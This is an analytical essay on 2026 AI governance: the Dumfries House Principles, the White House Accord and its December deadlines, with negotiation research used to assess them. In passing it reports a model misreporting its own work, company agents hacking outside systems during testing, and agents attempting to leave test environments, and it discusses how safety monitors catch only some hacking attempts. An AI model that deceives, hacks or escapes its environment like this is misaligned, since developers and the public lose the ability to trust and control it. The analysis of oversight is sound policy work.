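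The passages on human decisions are clearer, though they mostly concern the customers of AI companies. A hospital might use Larch's model to choose who gets a scarce drug. If a patient is refused and no doctor will reconsider, the patient can show that the hospital has ignored the principles. If a doctor approves all 400 of the model's recommendations in one afternoon, the human decision is probably a formality, but proving that would require the hospital's records. Larch hasn't clearly done anything wrong in either case.

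The principle "Safe, honest, and transparent by design" does apply to developers. But "by design" leaves it unclear whether good intentions are enough, since a company can try to train an honest model and end up with a deceptive one. In September, OpenAI found that Astra 6.1 sometimes misreported what it had done, and shelved it. It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the principle by building the model or complied by holding it back. "Transparent" is similarly unclear, because a model can show its reasoning to the user while its developer tells regulators nothing.

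In a statement included in the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, said what it would take to put the principles into practice. He called for clarity about who is accountable at every stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, along with continued testing and monitoring, and the means to intervene when something goes wrong. Larch could go further by setting a numerical limit. It might promise to test its model on 1,000 office tasks before release, publish how often the model misreported its work, and hold it back if the rate exceeded 1%. An outsider with access to the model could check whether Larch had complied.

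### Did the companies sign?

Press reports disagree about what the companies did. The BBC reported in its headline that they had agreed to ten rules, and LBC also wrote that leading firms had agreed the principles. Thesis9 called the companies signatories. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) more cautiously described guidelines "developed with" the companies.

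The companies did not sign the Principles. Freedom Bunker reported that none had formally done so, and Newsit.gr's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος* (2026), a Greek report, said they had signed no formal document. Neither is a leading source on the subject, but both fit the Ditchley Foundation's description of the palace guests as "those who have contributed to the development of the Principles". The foundation published the text and was best placed to announce any signatures.

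Royal sources told the news agency PA that the companies showed voluntary support by helping with the draft and attending the reception, but contributing to a text does not necessarily mean supporting it. Osborne went further for OpenAI, saying "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI", and Hassabis called them an important initiative. "Agreed" is therefore defensible if it means that the companies were content with the wording, but misleading if it suggests that they promised to follow the principles. The companies were willing to sign other documents, since Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all signed the Accord twelve days after the Dumfries House meeting.

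The missing signatures weaken the best argument for the principles. Thesis9 suggests that campaigners, journalists and regulators now have something concrete to quote when a company behaves badly, for example by removing any route to a human appeal. That could embarrass a company that praised the principles in front of the King. But a company that only sent someone to the talks can reply that it never accepted the sentence being quoted, which is hard to disprove because the talks were confidential.

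### What a host without power can offer

The King could bring together people who would not have met at SAFA. Huang had publicly opposed the slowdown that Hassabis supported, and both came to Scotland. The King also posed no regulatory threat, since he cannot open an investigation into anything an executive admits. Discussing the principles also carried far less antitrust risk than discussing a joint pause, because the principles do not limit any company's output.

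It helped that the King already knew some of the guests. The Next Web reported that he had met Huang in Washington in April, along with executives from Apple, Amazon and Google. Huang and Sam Altman had attended a banquet at Windsor Castle the previous September. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey credited both the glamour of royalty and Britain's position as an AI pioneer that is not competing with the United States and China for the lead.

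That position makes Britain useful to both sides, but Britain also has interests of its own. According to Reporter.gr, the British government hopes to act as an honest broker between the two powers, and the King's meetings are part of that effort. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at Surrey, thought the King brought a voice of reason to a polarised debate. He saw the aim as ensuring that Britain and other countries do not leave AI governance to the United States alone.

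The prestige of the King's meeting did not get Britain early access to models. Anthropic sent people to the meeting at Dumfries House. That week, Britain's AI Security Institute told members of parliament that the company had not let it, or any similar institute outside the United States, test Mythos 5.1 in advance. Attending was a smaller commitment than early testing, which would have let outsiders look for faults in an unreleased product.

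Private talks also help companies influence their host. The Next Web pointed out that nobody outside the room can tell whether such a gathering is convening or lobbying. British ministers attended while their government was seeking AI investment and a bigger role in setting international rules.

### Responses, and what comes next

Hassabis valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about people's values and their relationship with technology. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed the principles but worried about who decides. He told the BBC that recent cyberattacks and warnings that AI could soon undermine encryption show that companies cannot keep acting as if the decision were theirs alone. He added that governments had been courting the firms with incentives while the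 firms warned about their own products.

Russell's objection is hard to answer from the text, because shared values do not establish who may overrule a company that interprets them in its own favour. Hassabis said that safety and security research needs "an order of magnitude more resources and talent", and the companies could have turned this into a promise that outsiders could check. If each company had promised to increase its safety budget tenfold by a given date, an auditor could have compared its accounts from before and after to see whether it had done so.

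The companies have met twice in three months, but Ditchley has announced no further meeting, secretariat or review of progress. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, said that the story of AI was only beginning and that the foundation would keep supporting international efforts with various partners. The King hoped that the relationships formed during the work would "continue long into the future" and help put the principles into practice faster. Newsit.gr reported that he wanted the principles to become the basis of a future charter.

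The British government separately plans to use its G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI. Burnham wants leaders to ratify it in Manchester in November 2027, though he has also said that waiting until then would be too slow. An agreement between governments could set the red lines that the principles call for, but the United States, home to most of the companies at the King's meetings, has been asking the G20 not to set up any institutions or processes for governing AI.

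## The White House Accord of September 2026

Twelve days after the King's first meeting, six companies signed the White House Accord, which President Trump posted online late on 29 September 2026. The newsletter AI Central counted 308 words in the one-page text. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to NDTV Profit (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks explained in *AISN #83* (2026) that the title uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general because Trump prefers that name.

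### How the Accord came about

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, the Accord's main author, had opposed a stronger proposal that summer. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing Politico, he told Trump by phone in mid-August that he was against a body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, that would test advanced models before release. The White House was also considering a looser, voluntary scheme proposed by David Sacks and modelled on Hollywood's trade association. Elon Musk was among those who favoured the voluntary scheme.

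In late September Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. They discussed concerns about regulating AI, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea for the Accord came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles that the executives could agree on before they next saw Trump. Zuckerberg sent round a draft, and Huang helped gather support for it.

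Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed the story to Politico and described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Neither Zuckerberg nor Huang had joined the call for a slowdown earlier that month, so the companies that wanted one were responding to a draft by people who did not support it.

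Nearly two dozen executives attended the lunch in the White House East Room, Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026). It lasted almost two hours, which is little time to negotiate a technical agreement, so the advance draft probably settled most of the wording. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and in a new Quinnipiac poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter rules for AI.

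### Who signed and who did not

The chief executives of four companies signed: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for Nvidia. Musk signed for SpaceXAI, which he founded as xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Sam Altman gave the main speech at the company's developer conference that day, as Basu noted, which probably explains his absence. Trump also signed.

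Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch but did not sign. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir also did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. Apple did not attend, Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reported.

Press accounts of the lunch give no reasons for the missing signatures. The absence of AMD and Palantir is easy to understand because neither is mainly a developer of frontier models, although Nvidia isn't either. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon is harder to explain, since both had signed the 2023 White House pledges and the Seoul commitments, which were more demanding. Nadella had also supported "embedded evaluators" and deliberate pacing in September, according to Business Today's *‘If it’s not under human control, it’s not worth pursuing’*, so he is unlikely to have objected to outside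 auditors in principle.

### What the signatories promised

In the Accord's key sentence, the signatories say only that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. A former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investments criticized this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The negotiator wrote that a government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded this way.

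This criticism is right about that sentence but a little harsh on the whole text. Near the end, in the version The Western Journal quoted, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which would make it hard for a company to claim later that it had only expressed an opinion. The bigger weakness is how little the four layers specify.

| Layer | What the company does | What the text leaves open | What signatories already had |
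|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use | What counts as "robust" | All six had published a safety framework, though Nvidia's had no thresholds for dangerous abilities |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and gets faults fixed | Whether the team can stop a release | OpenAI had a safety group that could recommend but not decide |
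| External auditor | Has an outsider assess the controls | Who chooses the auditor, what it may see, and which tests it uses | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators |
| Board committee | Oversees the work and receives the reports | What makes the committee independent | OpenAI had a committee that oversaw safety decisions |

AI Central wrote that every frontier developer already had all four layers. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported more cautiously that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. The AP's account fits the evidence better. Anthropic, for example, promised in September to let evaluators into the company, but METR's staff were in place only by mid-October.

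The first layer's one real strength is that it covers training as well as release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a promise limited to finished products would not have covered the attack. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, and says models must not hack systems in unintended ways. It does not mention AI that speeds up its own development, which was Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down.

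"Robust" could describe very different amounts of monitoring. Suppose that Larch, the invented developer, runs 10,000 software agents during training and has a program read the logs of 200 of them, while its rival Rowan reads all of its agents' logs. Both could call their monitoring robust, and the signatories appointed no one to dispute either claim.

The second layer depends on what "empower" means in practice. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the lunch that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some people at OpenAI had evidently seen the danger, and a team that could only write memos would have been in much the same position as they were. A team with the power to halt a training run might have changed what happened. The Accord makes the team responsible for getting faults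 fixed but gives it no stated authority over the executives who would have to agree to the fixes.

The third layer attracted the most interest, partly because the Trump administration was endorsing it. Eastland reported that administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do outside assessments because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. Sacks, who was at the lunch, had called such assessments "pseudoscience". Trump's signature made it easier for a company to hire evaluators without seeming to defy the White House.

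National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compared the third layer to the independent testing that banks and public companies already accept, where managers are not the only judges of whether their controls work. But an accountant checks a company's books against published accounting rules, and the Accord contains no equivalent rules for AI. Under the Accord, the company decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended".

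Suppose Larch designs a monitor to catch 70% of its agents' hacking attempts. The auditor stages 1,000 attempts and the monitor catches 705. Larch passes because the monitor is operating as intended, even though 295 attempts got through. Under a stricter wording, the auditor would have judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable, but the signatories would have had to agree on a limit.

The Accord also lets each company pick its own auditor. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted this as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. But a company could also look for a lenient auditor, and the four layers don't require it to publish the auditor's findings.

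The fourth layer brings safety to the board so that it does not remain a purely technical matter for engineers, as Business Standard explained. At Meta, where the chief AI officer has had the final decision under the company's safety framework, a committee with real authority would be a significant change. But the Accord does not define independence, and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him. The committee must "ensure" that the company fixes any faults, but the Accord sets no deadline and gives the committee no stated power to stop work in the meantime.

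The Accord is less detailed than the 2023 pledges, as the homeland security article concluded. The 2023 list covered the theft of model weights, public reports on models and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. But the Accord adds two things that list lacked, a continuing audit of a company's controls and a role for its board.

### The promise to keep meeting

The former negotiator found the word "will" only once, near the end of the Accord, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". This clause makes the Accord a standing forum.

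The Accord provides very little structure for a standing forum. It does not specify how often the forum meets, who chairs it, how members vote, whether anyone keeps minutes or how another company can join. "Regular" meetings could mean two a year or one every five years. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the Accord contained no dates of any kind until the companies met the government's task force in December.

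The missing voting rule could matter most. Suppose five of the six companies want a standard that bars connecting a model to the internet during a hacking test, and the sixth objects. If the group needs unanimity, the least willing company has a veto. If it decides by majority, the sixth company may ignore the result because it never agreed to obey a majority. The five could adopt the standard among themselves, but they could have done that without the Accord.

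The meetings also overlap with the work of the Frontier Model Forum and SAFA, the planned standards body. All three groups could write guidance on how to audit a model, and the Accord does not determine whose guidance would take precedence. The Accord includes Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which belong to neither of the other groups, and Meta, which is outside SAFA.

Competition law is another difficulty. A president's signature on a voluntary text gives the companies no antitrust immunity, even though "establish standards" sounds like official permission to agree on rules. Six large companies meeting in private would not clearly qualify as a standards body under the 2004 law. A shared limit on what they may release would carry the same antitrust risk as before the accord.

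Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon choose someone to oversee the agreement, AP reported. That plan led to the task force, but the Accord does not give the government a seat at the companies' meetings or a copy of their conclusions.

### What the leaders had asked for

Seventeen days before the lunch, four of these companies' leaders had backed a slowdown. The table compares the main positions from earlier in September with the signed text.

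| Position before the lunch | Who held it | What the Accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators should have an employee's access | Amodei, Altman | An external auditor, with no stated level of access |
| The law should require evaluators at every frontier company | Amodei | A remark that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law |
| The industry needs common safety standards | Amodei, Hassabis | A promise to meet and establish them |
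| Companies should limit the pace of unchecked progress | Amodei | Nothing |
| The government should grant a narrow antitrust waiver | Amodei | Nothing |
| The United States should seek an agreement with China | Amodei | Nothing |
| Each company should hold back its own unsafe products | Huang | An opening statement that every company is responsible for its own technology |

The Accord omits every proposal that would have slowed development. Its opening sentence is closest to the view of Huang and Zuckerberg, who had both argued against coordination and for each company taking care of its own products. This is not surprising, since Zuckerberg drafted the text. The Accord starts from the belief that each company can be careful enough alone, whereas Amodei had argued in his essay that competition prevents this.

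Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly demanded more than they signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a law, and OpenAI had also dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. AI Central argued that the same was true of all the signatories, but this is wrong about Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had made no such demands. Musk had done little more than agree with Amodei.

This mix of signatories largely explains the result. Because everyone had to sign, the text could include only what the most reluctant signatory would accept, and Trump had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier. The three founders of SAFA could presumably have agreed on stricter terms, but only for themselves.

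Amodei could have had good reasons to sign. He and Trump had a private dinner two days before the lunch, and afterwards Trump endorsed outside audits and told reporters that Amodei "has been fantastic". Refusing to sign would not have added a limit on the pace of AI development to the text, and Anthropic might have lost its influence over what came next. But by signing, a company famous for wanting limits helped present an agreement without any as the industry's answer.

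### How people read the Accord

Trump said the Accord was "morally binding" because the companies themselves were at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also compared it to a constitution. Johnson, standing beside him, described it more modestly and more accurately as a "statement of principles" with voluntary commitments. A constitution usually comes with courts that can overrule the people in power, but the Accord names no federal agency to supervise it and sets no penalties.

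The accord's four layers give a company's rivals no role in checking it, and the regular meetings are for writing standards, not for inspecting one another. Trump and Musk described the arrangement differently. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Trump predicted the companies would be "policing each other", and that Musk called it "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than companies grading only their own. Musk may have been thinking of his separate proposal for rivals to test each other's models.

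Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the Accord a start, but they seem to have meant different things. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was not "the only thing that we will ever do" and that the whole industry could come to it. He presented it as a start on standards that companies would set. Amodei said that the technology had very real risks and that "the mechanism, how we address those risks is still under discussion", which suggests that the four layers were not yet that mechanism. Sacks saw less left to do, and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

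Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren called the Accord "a recipe for disaster", according to AI Central, and Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that Trump was unserious about the risks of AI. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution argued more specifically in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Larch's monitor, with its 70% target, is an example of what that freedom allows. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger.

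The most useful assessment came from Cato, which liked the Accord but found large gaps in it. An outside auditor may discover a faulty process before anyone is hurt, and after an accident its reports could help a court distinguish recklessness from bad luck. Cato also praised the Accord for setting out the companies' duties clearly. That praise is generous, because Cato asks in the same article who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust".

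Cato worried mainly that an administration with undefined powers could punish a company it disliked. The Accord does not define what officials may do to a company that falls short, or whether a clean audit would protect it from legal action. Officials might sue the company, or use export controls to keep its models off the market, as they did to Anthropic in June. Critics on the left, by contrast, mostly feared that the government would do too little to the companies.

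The wording also matters to companies that did not sign. Cato pointed out that courts might eventually treat the four layers as the normal standard of care and judge a new frontier developer by them, even though it had signed nothing. Smaller companies would then be held to rules they had no part in writing. AI Central thought this was the purpose of the clause about future laws, since the signatories already have safety staff and boards to oversee them, while a smaller rival would have to pay to set up both.

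The cost would depend on which parts of the Accord Congress copied. Any company with a board can set up a committee cheaply, but giving six outside evaluators desks and the same access as employees would be a serious expense for a start-up. A law could exempt weaker models, as Hassabis had proposed for his standards body, and could supply the limits and definitions that the Accord lacks. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that week that Congress would eventually have to legislate on AI safety, according to Asianet Newsable. If it does, it could use Zuckerberg's page as a first draft, and the companies that signed the page will have an interest in keeping the law close to it.

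## The December 2026 deadlines, and what deadlines do to agreements

The White House Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the government's task force met the six signatories and set some. The companies now have five promises to keep within two months. A deadline makes it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but it can also affect what the company is willing to promise.

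### The task force and its own deadline

Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, knows one form of self-regulation well because he led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks as members.

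They disagree about how much the government should do. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or protect the biggest companies from competition. Kupor thought rigid rules could become obsolete almost immediately, and said AI regulation might end up divided among several agencies. A group this divided would probably find it easier to ask for an auditor than to limit what a model may do.

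The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has until 12 February 2027 to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

At the same meeting it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last area covers the failures that worried Amodei and Pachocki in September. Sacks, who co-chairs the council, has scorned outside safety assessments, so critics may doubt that the report will recommend many.

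Kupor had sounded tougher in an interview on 12 October, when he said officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. The December promises are the first real chance to see whether anyone in government will check that the companies have done what they said.

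### What the companies agreed on 3 December

Stan reported that Clayton and all three vice chairs attended the meeting, along with Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA mentioned only "representatives" of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor's report, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes, called them "company leaders" in one sentence and "representatives" in the next. None of these accounts names anyone from a company, so it is less clear who spoke for the companies. Their rank matters because a chief executive can order a department to hire an auditor, which a lobbyist can only request.

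That evening the White House published the commitments on X through its Rapid Response 47 account. The public record is a government post describing what the companies agreed to, without their signatures. A company that later disputes a promise can argue about the government's wording as well as its own conduct.

The table sets out the five promises and what each might amount to.

| Promise | What would count as done | Who could verify it | How a company could do it in name only |
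|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December | Named staff have the job and have started | Employees, and later the auditor | Rename a group that already exists |
| Hire an external auditor by 31 December | The company and the auditor have signed a contract | The auditor, or anyone if they announce it | Buy a short review of written policies |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls by 31 December | The plan is public and has dates in it | Anyone | Put every difficult step years away |
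| Have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 | Staff have to follow a written standard | The auditor, if its contract covers this | Write down current practice and call it the minimum |
| Aim to hold a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 | Directors meet and examine compliance with the Accord | The directors, since minutes are normally private | Listen to a short presentation from management |

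The roadmap is the only item the companies have to announce. A company could keep or break its other four promises without telling the public. If Larch, the invented developer, has not mentioned an auditor by 1 January, outsiders won't know whether it failed to hire one or hired one and kept the name private.

The statement leaves the auditor's job unclear. According to CNA, the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This could mean that the auditor will monitor the models' safety, but Stan's list applies that phrase only to the internal team, and under the Accord the auditor assesses a company's controls. If Larch's model were dangerous even though every control worked as designed, an auditor with the broader job could report the danger, while one with the narrower job could report only that the controls worked.

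The September Accord also referred to models that access systems in "unintended ways", which the December statement changed to "unexpected ways". This may be an accident of drafting, but it could narrow what the statement covers. Suppose Larch knows from its tests that about 2 in 100 of its agents try to leave their test environment. Larch would then expect further attempts, even though it doesn't intend them, so the December wording might not apply.

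The promise about the board has the weakest verb. The companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, so a company that tries and fails has kept its word. That is strange for what may be the easiest item on the list, since a few directors can meet by video. The reason may be innocent, because an independent committee sets its own agenda and an executive perhaps should not promise a meeting on its behalf. Some of the companies may also have to create the committee first. Even so, "will ask the committee to meet by 31 January" would have preserved the directors' independence and committed the company to a definite action.

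### Working through the timetable

The companies signed the Accord on 29 September but had no deadlines until 65 days later. They then had 28 days to hire an auditor and 59 to set minimum standards.

Twenty-eight days in December, only 19 of them working days excluding Christmas Day, is a short time to hire an auditor. A careful company would want to compare several auditors, check each for conflicts of interest, and decide which secrets they may see and what they may publish. A determined company can move at about this speed. Anthropic had METR's staff in place within 33 days of Amodei's promise, though the two organisations had worked together before.

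Anthropic may therefore be able to keep this promise by pointing to METR or Accenture, without hiring anyone new. OpenAI had also promised in September to let evaluators in. The deadline requires more of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, whose leaders had made no such promise. Those three companies will therefore provide the best evidence of whether the deadline changed anything.

The deadlines are in an odd order, because Larch has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. This could work well if the auditor helps Larch find gaps in a draft. But an auditor that helps write a standard will later be judging partly its own work. Larch may also be tempted to agree on the scope of the audit before it has decided what its controls should achieve.

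The standards and the board's review then fall due on the same day, 31 January, which is a Sunday. Larch could adopt its standards on Friday afternoon and have its directors review compliance an hour later. The directors would have no audit report and no record of how the standards worked in practice.

As Stan pointed out, no auditor has to finish any work by a set date. American law, by contrast, requires a large listed company to file its annual report, including audited accounts, within 60 days of the end of its financial year. A separate deadline for hiring the auditor is hardly necessary, because a company that hires one too late will miss the filing date. If the task force had asked for a first audit report by, say, 30 June, each company would have had to hire an auditor soon anyway.

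The missing date also weakens the administration's argument for this approach. Curi reported that Kupor and other officials believe outside audits and reports to boards have severe implications under securities law, comparable to traditional government oversight. A director who has read an alarming report can hardly claim later not to have known about the problem, but until an auditor writes one, directors may have little they could be accused of ignoring.

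The task force's own window closes 12 days after the last of these dates, which is convenient for the task force. It could tell the president that the six companies had kept all 30 promises, five each, although no company had yet received an auditor's findings.

### What experiments on deadlines found

*The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker, is the best-known work on how deadlines change negotiations. It pooled four laboratory experiments in which pairs of strangers bargained through computers over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of a prize. They had a fixed number of minutes, and if they did not agree in time, neither could win anything.

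The prizes were sometimes unequal, so that the players could disagree about which division of the tickets was fair. Suppose one player can win $20 and the other $5. If each gets 50 tickets, they have equal chances, but the first player's tickets are worth $10 on average and the second's only $2.50. If the first player takes 20 tickets and the second takes 80, each can expect $4 on average.

Roughly two in five agreements came in the last 30 seconds, which is about 4% of a 12-minute session, and about half of those came in the last five seconds. The experiments were designed to test other things, such as the effect of players knowing each other's prizes. Those variations affected how players split the tickets much more than they affected the rush at the end. Players lost nothing by waiting until the final moment, and giving way early could look like weakness, but some pairs waited too long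 and got nothing.

An agreement reached late can still be a good one. Peter Carnevale and Edward Lawler studied the quality of agreements in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations* (1986). In an integrative agreement, each side gives way on whatever it cares about less. Suppose winning the first of two issues is worth 8 to Larch and 2 to its rival Rowan, and winning the second is worth 2 to Larch and 8 to Rowan. Each gets 5 if they split both issues evenly, but 8 if each takes the issue it values more. To discover this, they have to tell each other something about what they want.

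Carnevale and Lawler varied how much time negotiators had and whether they were to cooperate or care only about their own results. Under high time pressure, the self-interested negotiators competed harder, exchanged less information, failed to agree more often and reached worse deals. The cooperative pairs did well whether or not they were short of time.

In *Myopic Prediction, Self-Destructive Secrecy, and the Unexpected Benefits of Revealing Final Deadlines in Negotiation* (2004), Don Moore tested whether negotiators do better by hiding a final deadline from the other side. Those who revealed their deadline got better deals, because the other side then made concessions faster. Those who hid it had to hurry while their counterparts, unaware of the deadline, took their time. Many people with such a deadline expect to do worse if they reveal it because they imagine the other side will just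 wait, even though the deadline ends the talks for both sides.

### How far the laboratory carries over

All three studies concern deadlines for reaching an agreement, whereas the December dates are for carrying one out. Building a system to monitor thousands of software agents takes much longer than the five seconds in which two bargainers can settle. The laboratory results apply more directly to the meeting on 3 December, the lunch that produced the Accord, and the contracts that companies and auditors have to negotiate before the end of the year. Based on the evidence from Roth and his colleagues, several of those contracts will probably appear in the last week, with the hardest clauses settled late or left vague.

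The penalty for missing the deadline was also much clearer in the laboratory, where a pair of students who ran out of time lost the prize. If Larch has no auditor on 1 January, it can keep training and selling models and attending meetings. The Seoul deadline, which also carried no penalty, was a closer match, and many companies missed it.

Carnevale and Lawler's result is probably the most relevant, but it is debatable which half applies. The six competitors look like self-interested negotiators. If they are, short deadlines will make them guarded, and they will miss trades that would leave everyone safer. For example, Meta might accept deeper audits in exchange for more time to adapt the standards to downloadable models. But the leaders of four of the six companies had called for cooperation in September. The experiment also tested pairs of people following an instruction, not six corporations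 whose lawyers have antitrust concerns.

Moore's finding carries over least well, because it depends on both sides losing if the talks fail. The task force's date of 12 February is public, so the companies know that officials want results before then. But if the companies offer nothing, they keep their current freedom unless legislators pass a law. Revealing a deadline helps a negotiator much less when the other side is content without a deal.

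The experiments also involved no outsiders who could be harmed by a careless agreement, because the players were only dividing a prize between themselves. A weak agreement on AI safety could satisfy the task force and all six companies while leaving the public with most of the risk.

### Do dates force action or favour easy promises?

One view of the December deadlines is that dates force companies to do things they would otherwise delay forever. Companies do tend to put off undated promises, as the Frontier Model Forum did with its promise of an advisory board. By contrast, most of the original Seoul signatories had at least a draft framework by their deadline. Part of the reason may be that a manager who has to get a contract signed by 31 December can demand an answer from the legal department this week.

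Semafor wrote, in a passage quoted by Political Wire, that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That is fair in one respect, because all six companies can now miss a deadline under the Accord, which was not possible before 3 December.

The other view is that a short deadline mostly determines which promises people make. If Larch is asked in early December what it can finish by New Year, it will offer to appoint a committee, which takes ten days, rather than rebuild the isolation around its training servers, which takes 180 days, even if the rebuild would prevent 50 times as many break-ins. This answer need not be cynical, since Larch may just want to promise something it can deliver.

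The December list fits this view well, since all five items are procedural. The Accord also calls for auditors to assess the controls, companies to fix any faults the auditors find, and regular meetings to set common standards, but it gives no dates for these. Each would take longer than two months to do properly, and two of them could produce results that a company would not like.

A more charitable explanation is that any sensible plan would begin by setting standards and starting audits, so the presence of these steps on the first list proves little. The next list will be better evidence. If the task force sets dates in February for completed audits and for repairs, the December deadlines will look like first steps. If the companies report that everything is complete and no further dates follow, the critics will have been right.

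The two views are compatible, and the evidence so far partly supports both. A deadline probably makes a company more likely to do what it promised, but a near deadline also makes it more likely to promise something small. A high completion rate on 31 December would therefore be weak evidence of safety, because the companies helped choose targets they could reach. Six contracts that let auditors test the models, with a fixed date for their findings, would be much stronger evidence.

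Longer deadlines may not solve the problem, because a promise for 2029 lets everyone relax, and many of the people who made it may have changed jobs by then. It is better to divide a long task and set a deadline for each part. Larch could promise to isolate a quarter of its training servers by 31 January and all of them by 30 June. An auditor could count the isolated servers in January and see early whether Larch was falling behind.

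### A dated promise about encryption

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the six signatories, made a very different kind of dated promise on 5 December. They announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a routine software fix won't remove them. Both companies had promptly reported them to the US government.

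The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematical problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had already published standards for it, designed to resist both future quantum computers and ordinary ones. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, which gave them 207 days, and to finish the critical systems sooner. American and British officials had been aiming for the start of 2031, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, so the two companies intend to finish about three and a half years before that target.

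This promise describes a result, because on 30 June 2027 a given system will either use the new methods or not. If Larch had made the same promise for 400 systems and moved only 380 by that date, it would have missed its target by 20, even if it had set up committees to manage the work.

Outsiders can check part of the promise. When two computers open a secure connection, they first agree on an encryption method, and anyone can test which methods a company's public servers accept. Internal networks and stored files are harder to see, so a full check would need someone inside the company. The statement does not define "critical systems" or set a separate deadline for them, and it includes no penalty, so the promise is not binding.

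Such a date was possible because NIST had already developed the standards. The agency asked cryptographers for proposals in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024, after researchers around the world had spent years trying to break the candidates. AI companies have 59 days to write their minimum standards for controlling models, and each writes its own. A short deadline can work for meeting a good standard that already exists, but it encourages companies that still have to write one to copy their existing practices.

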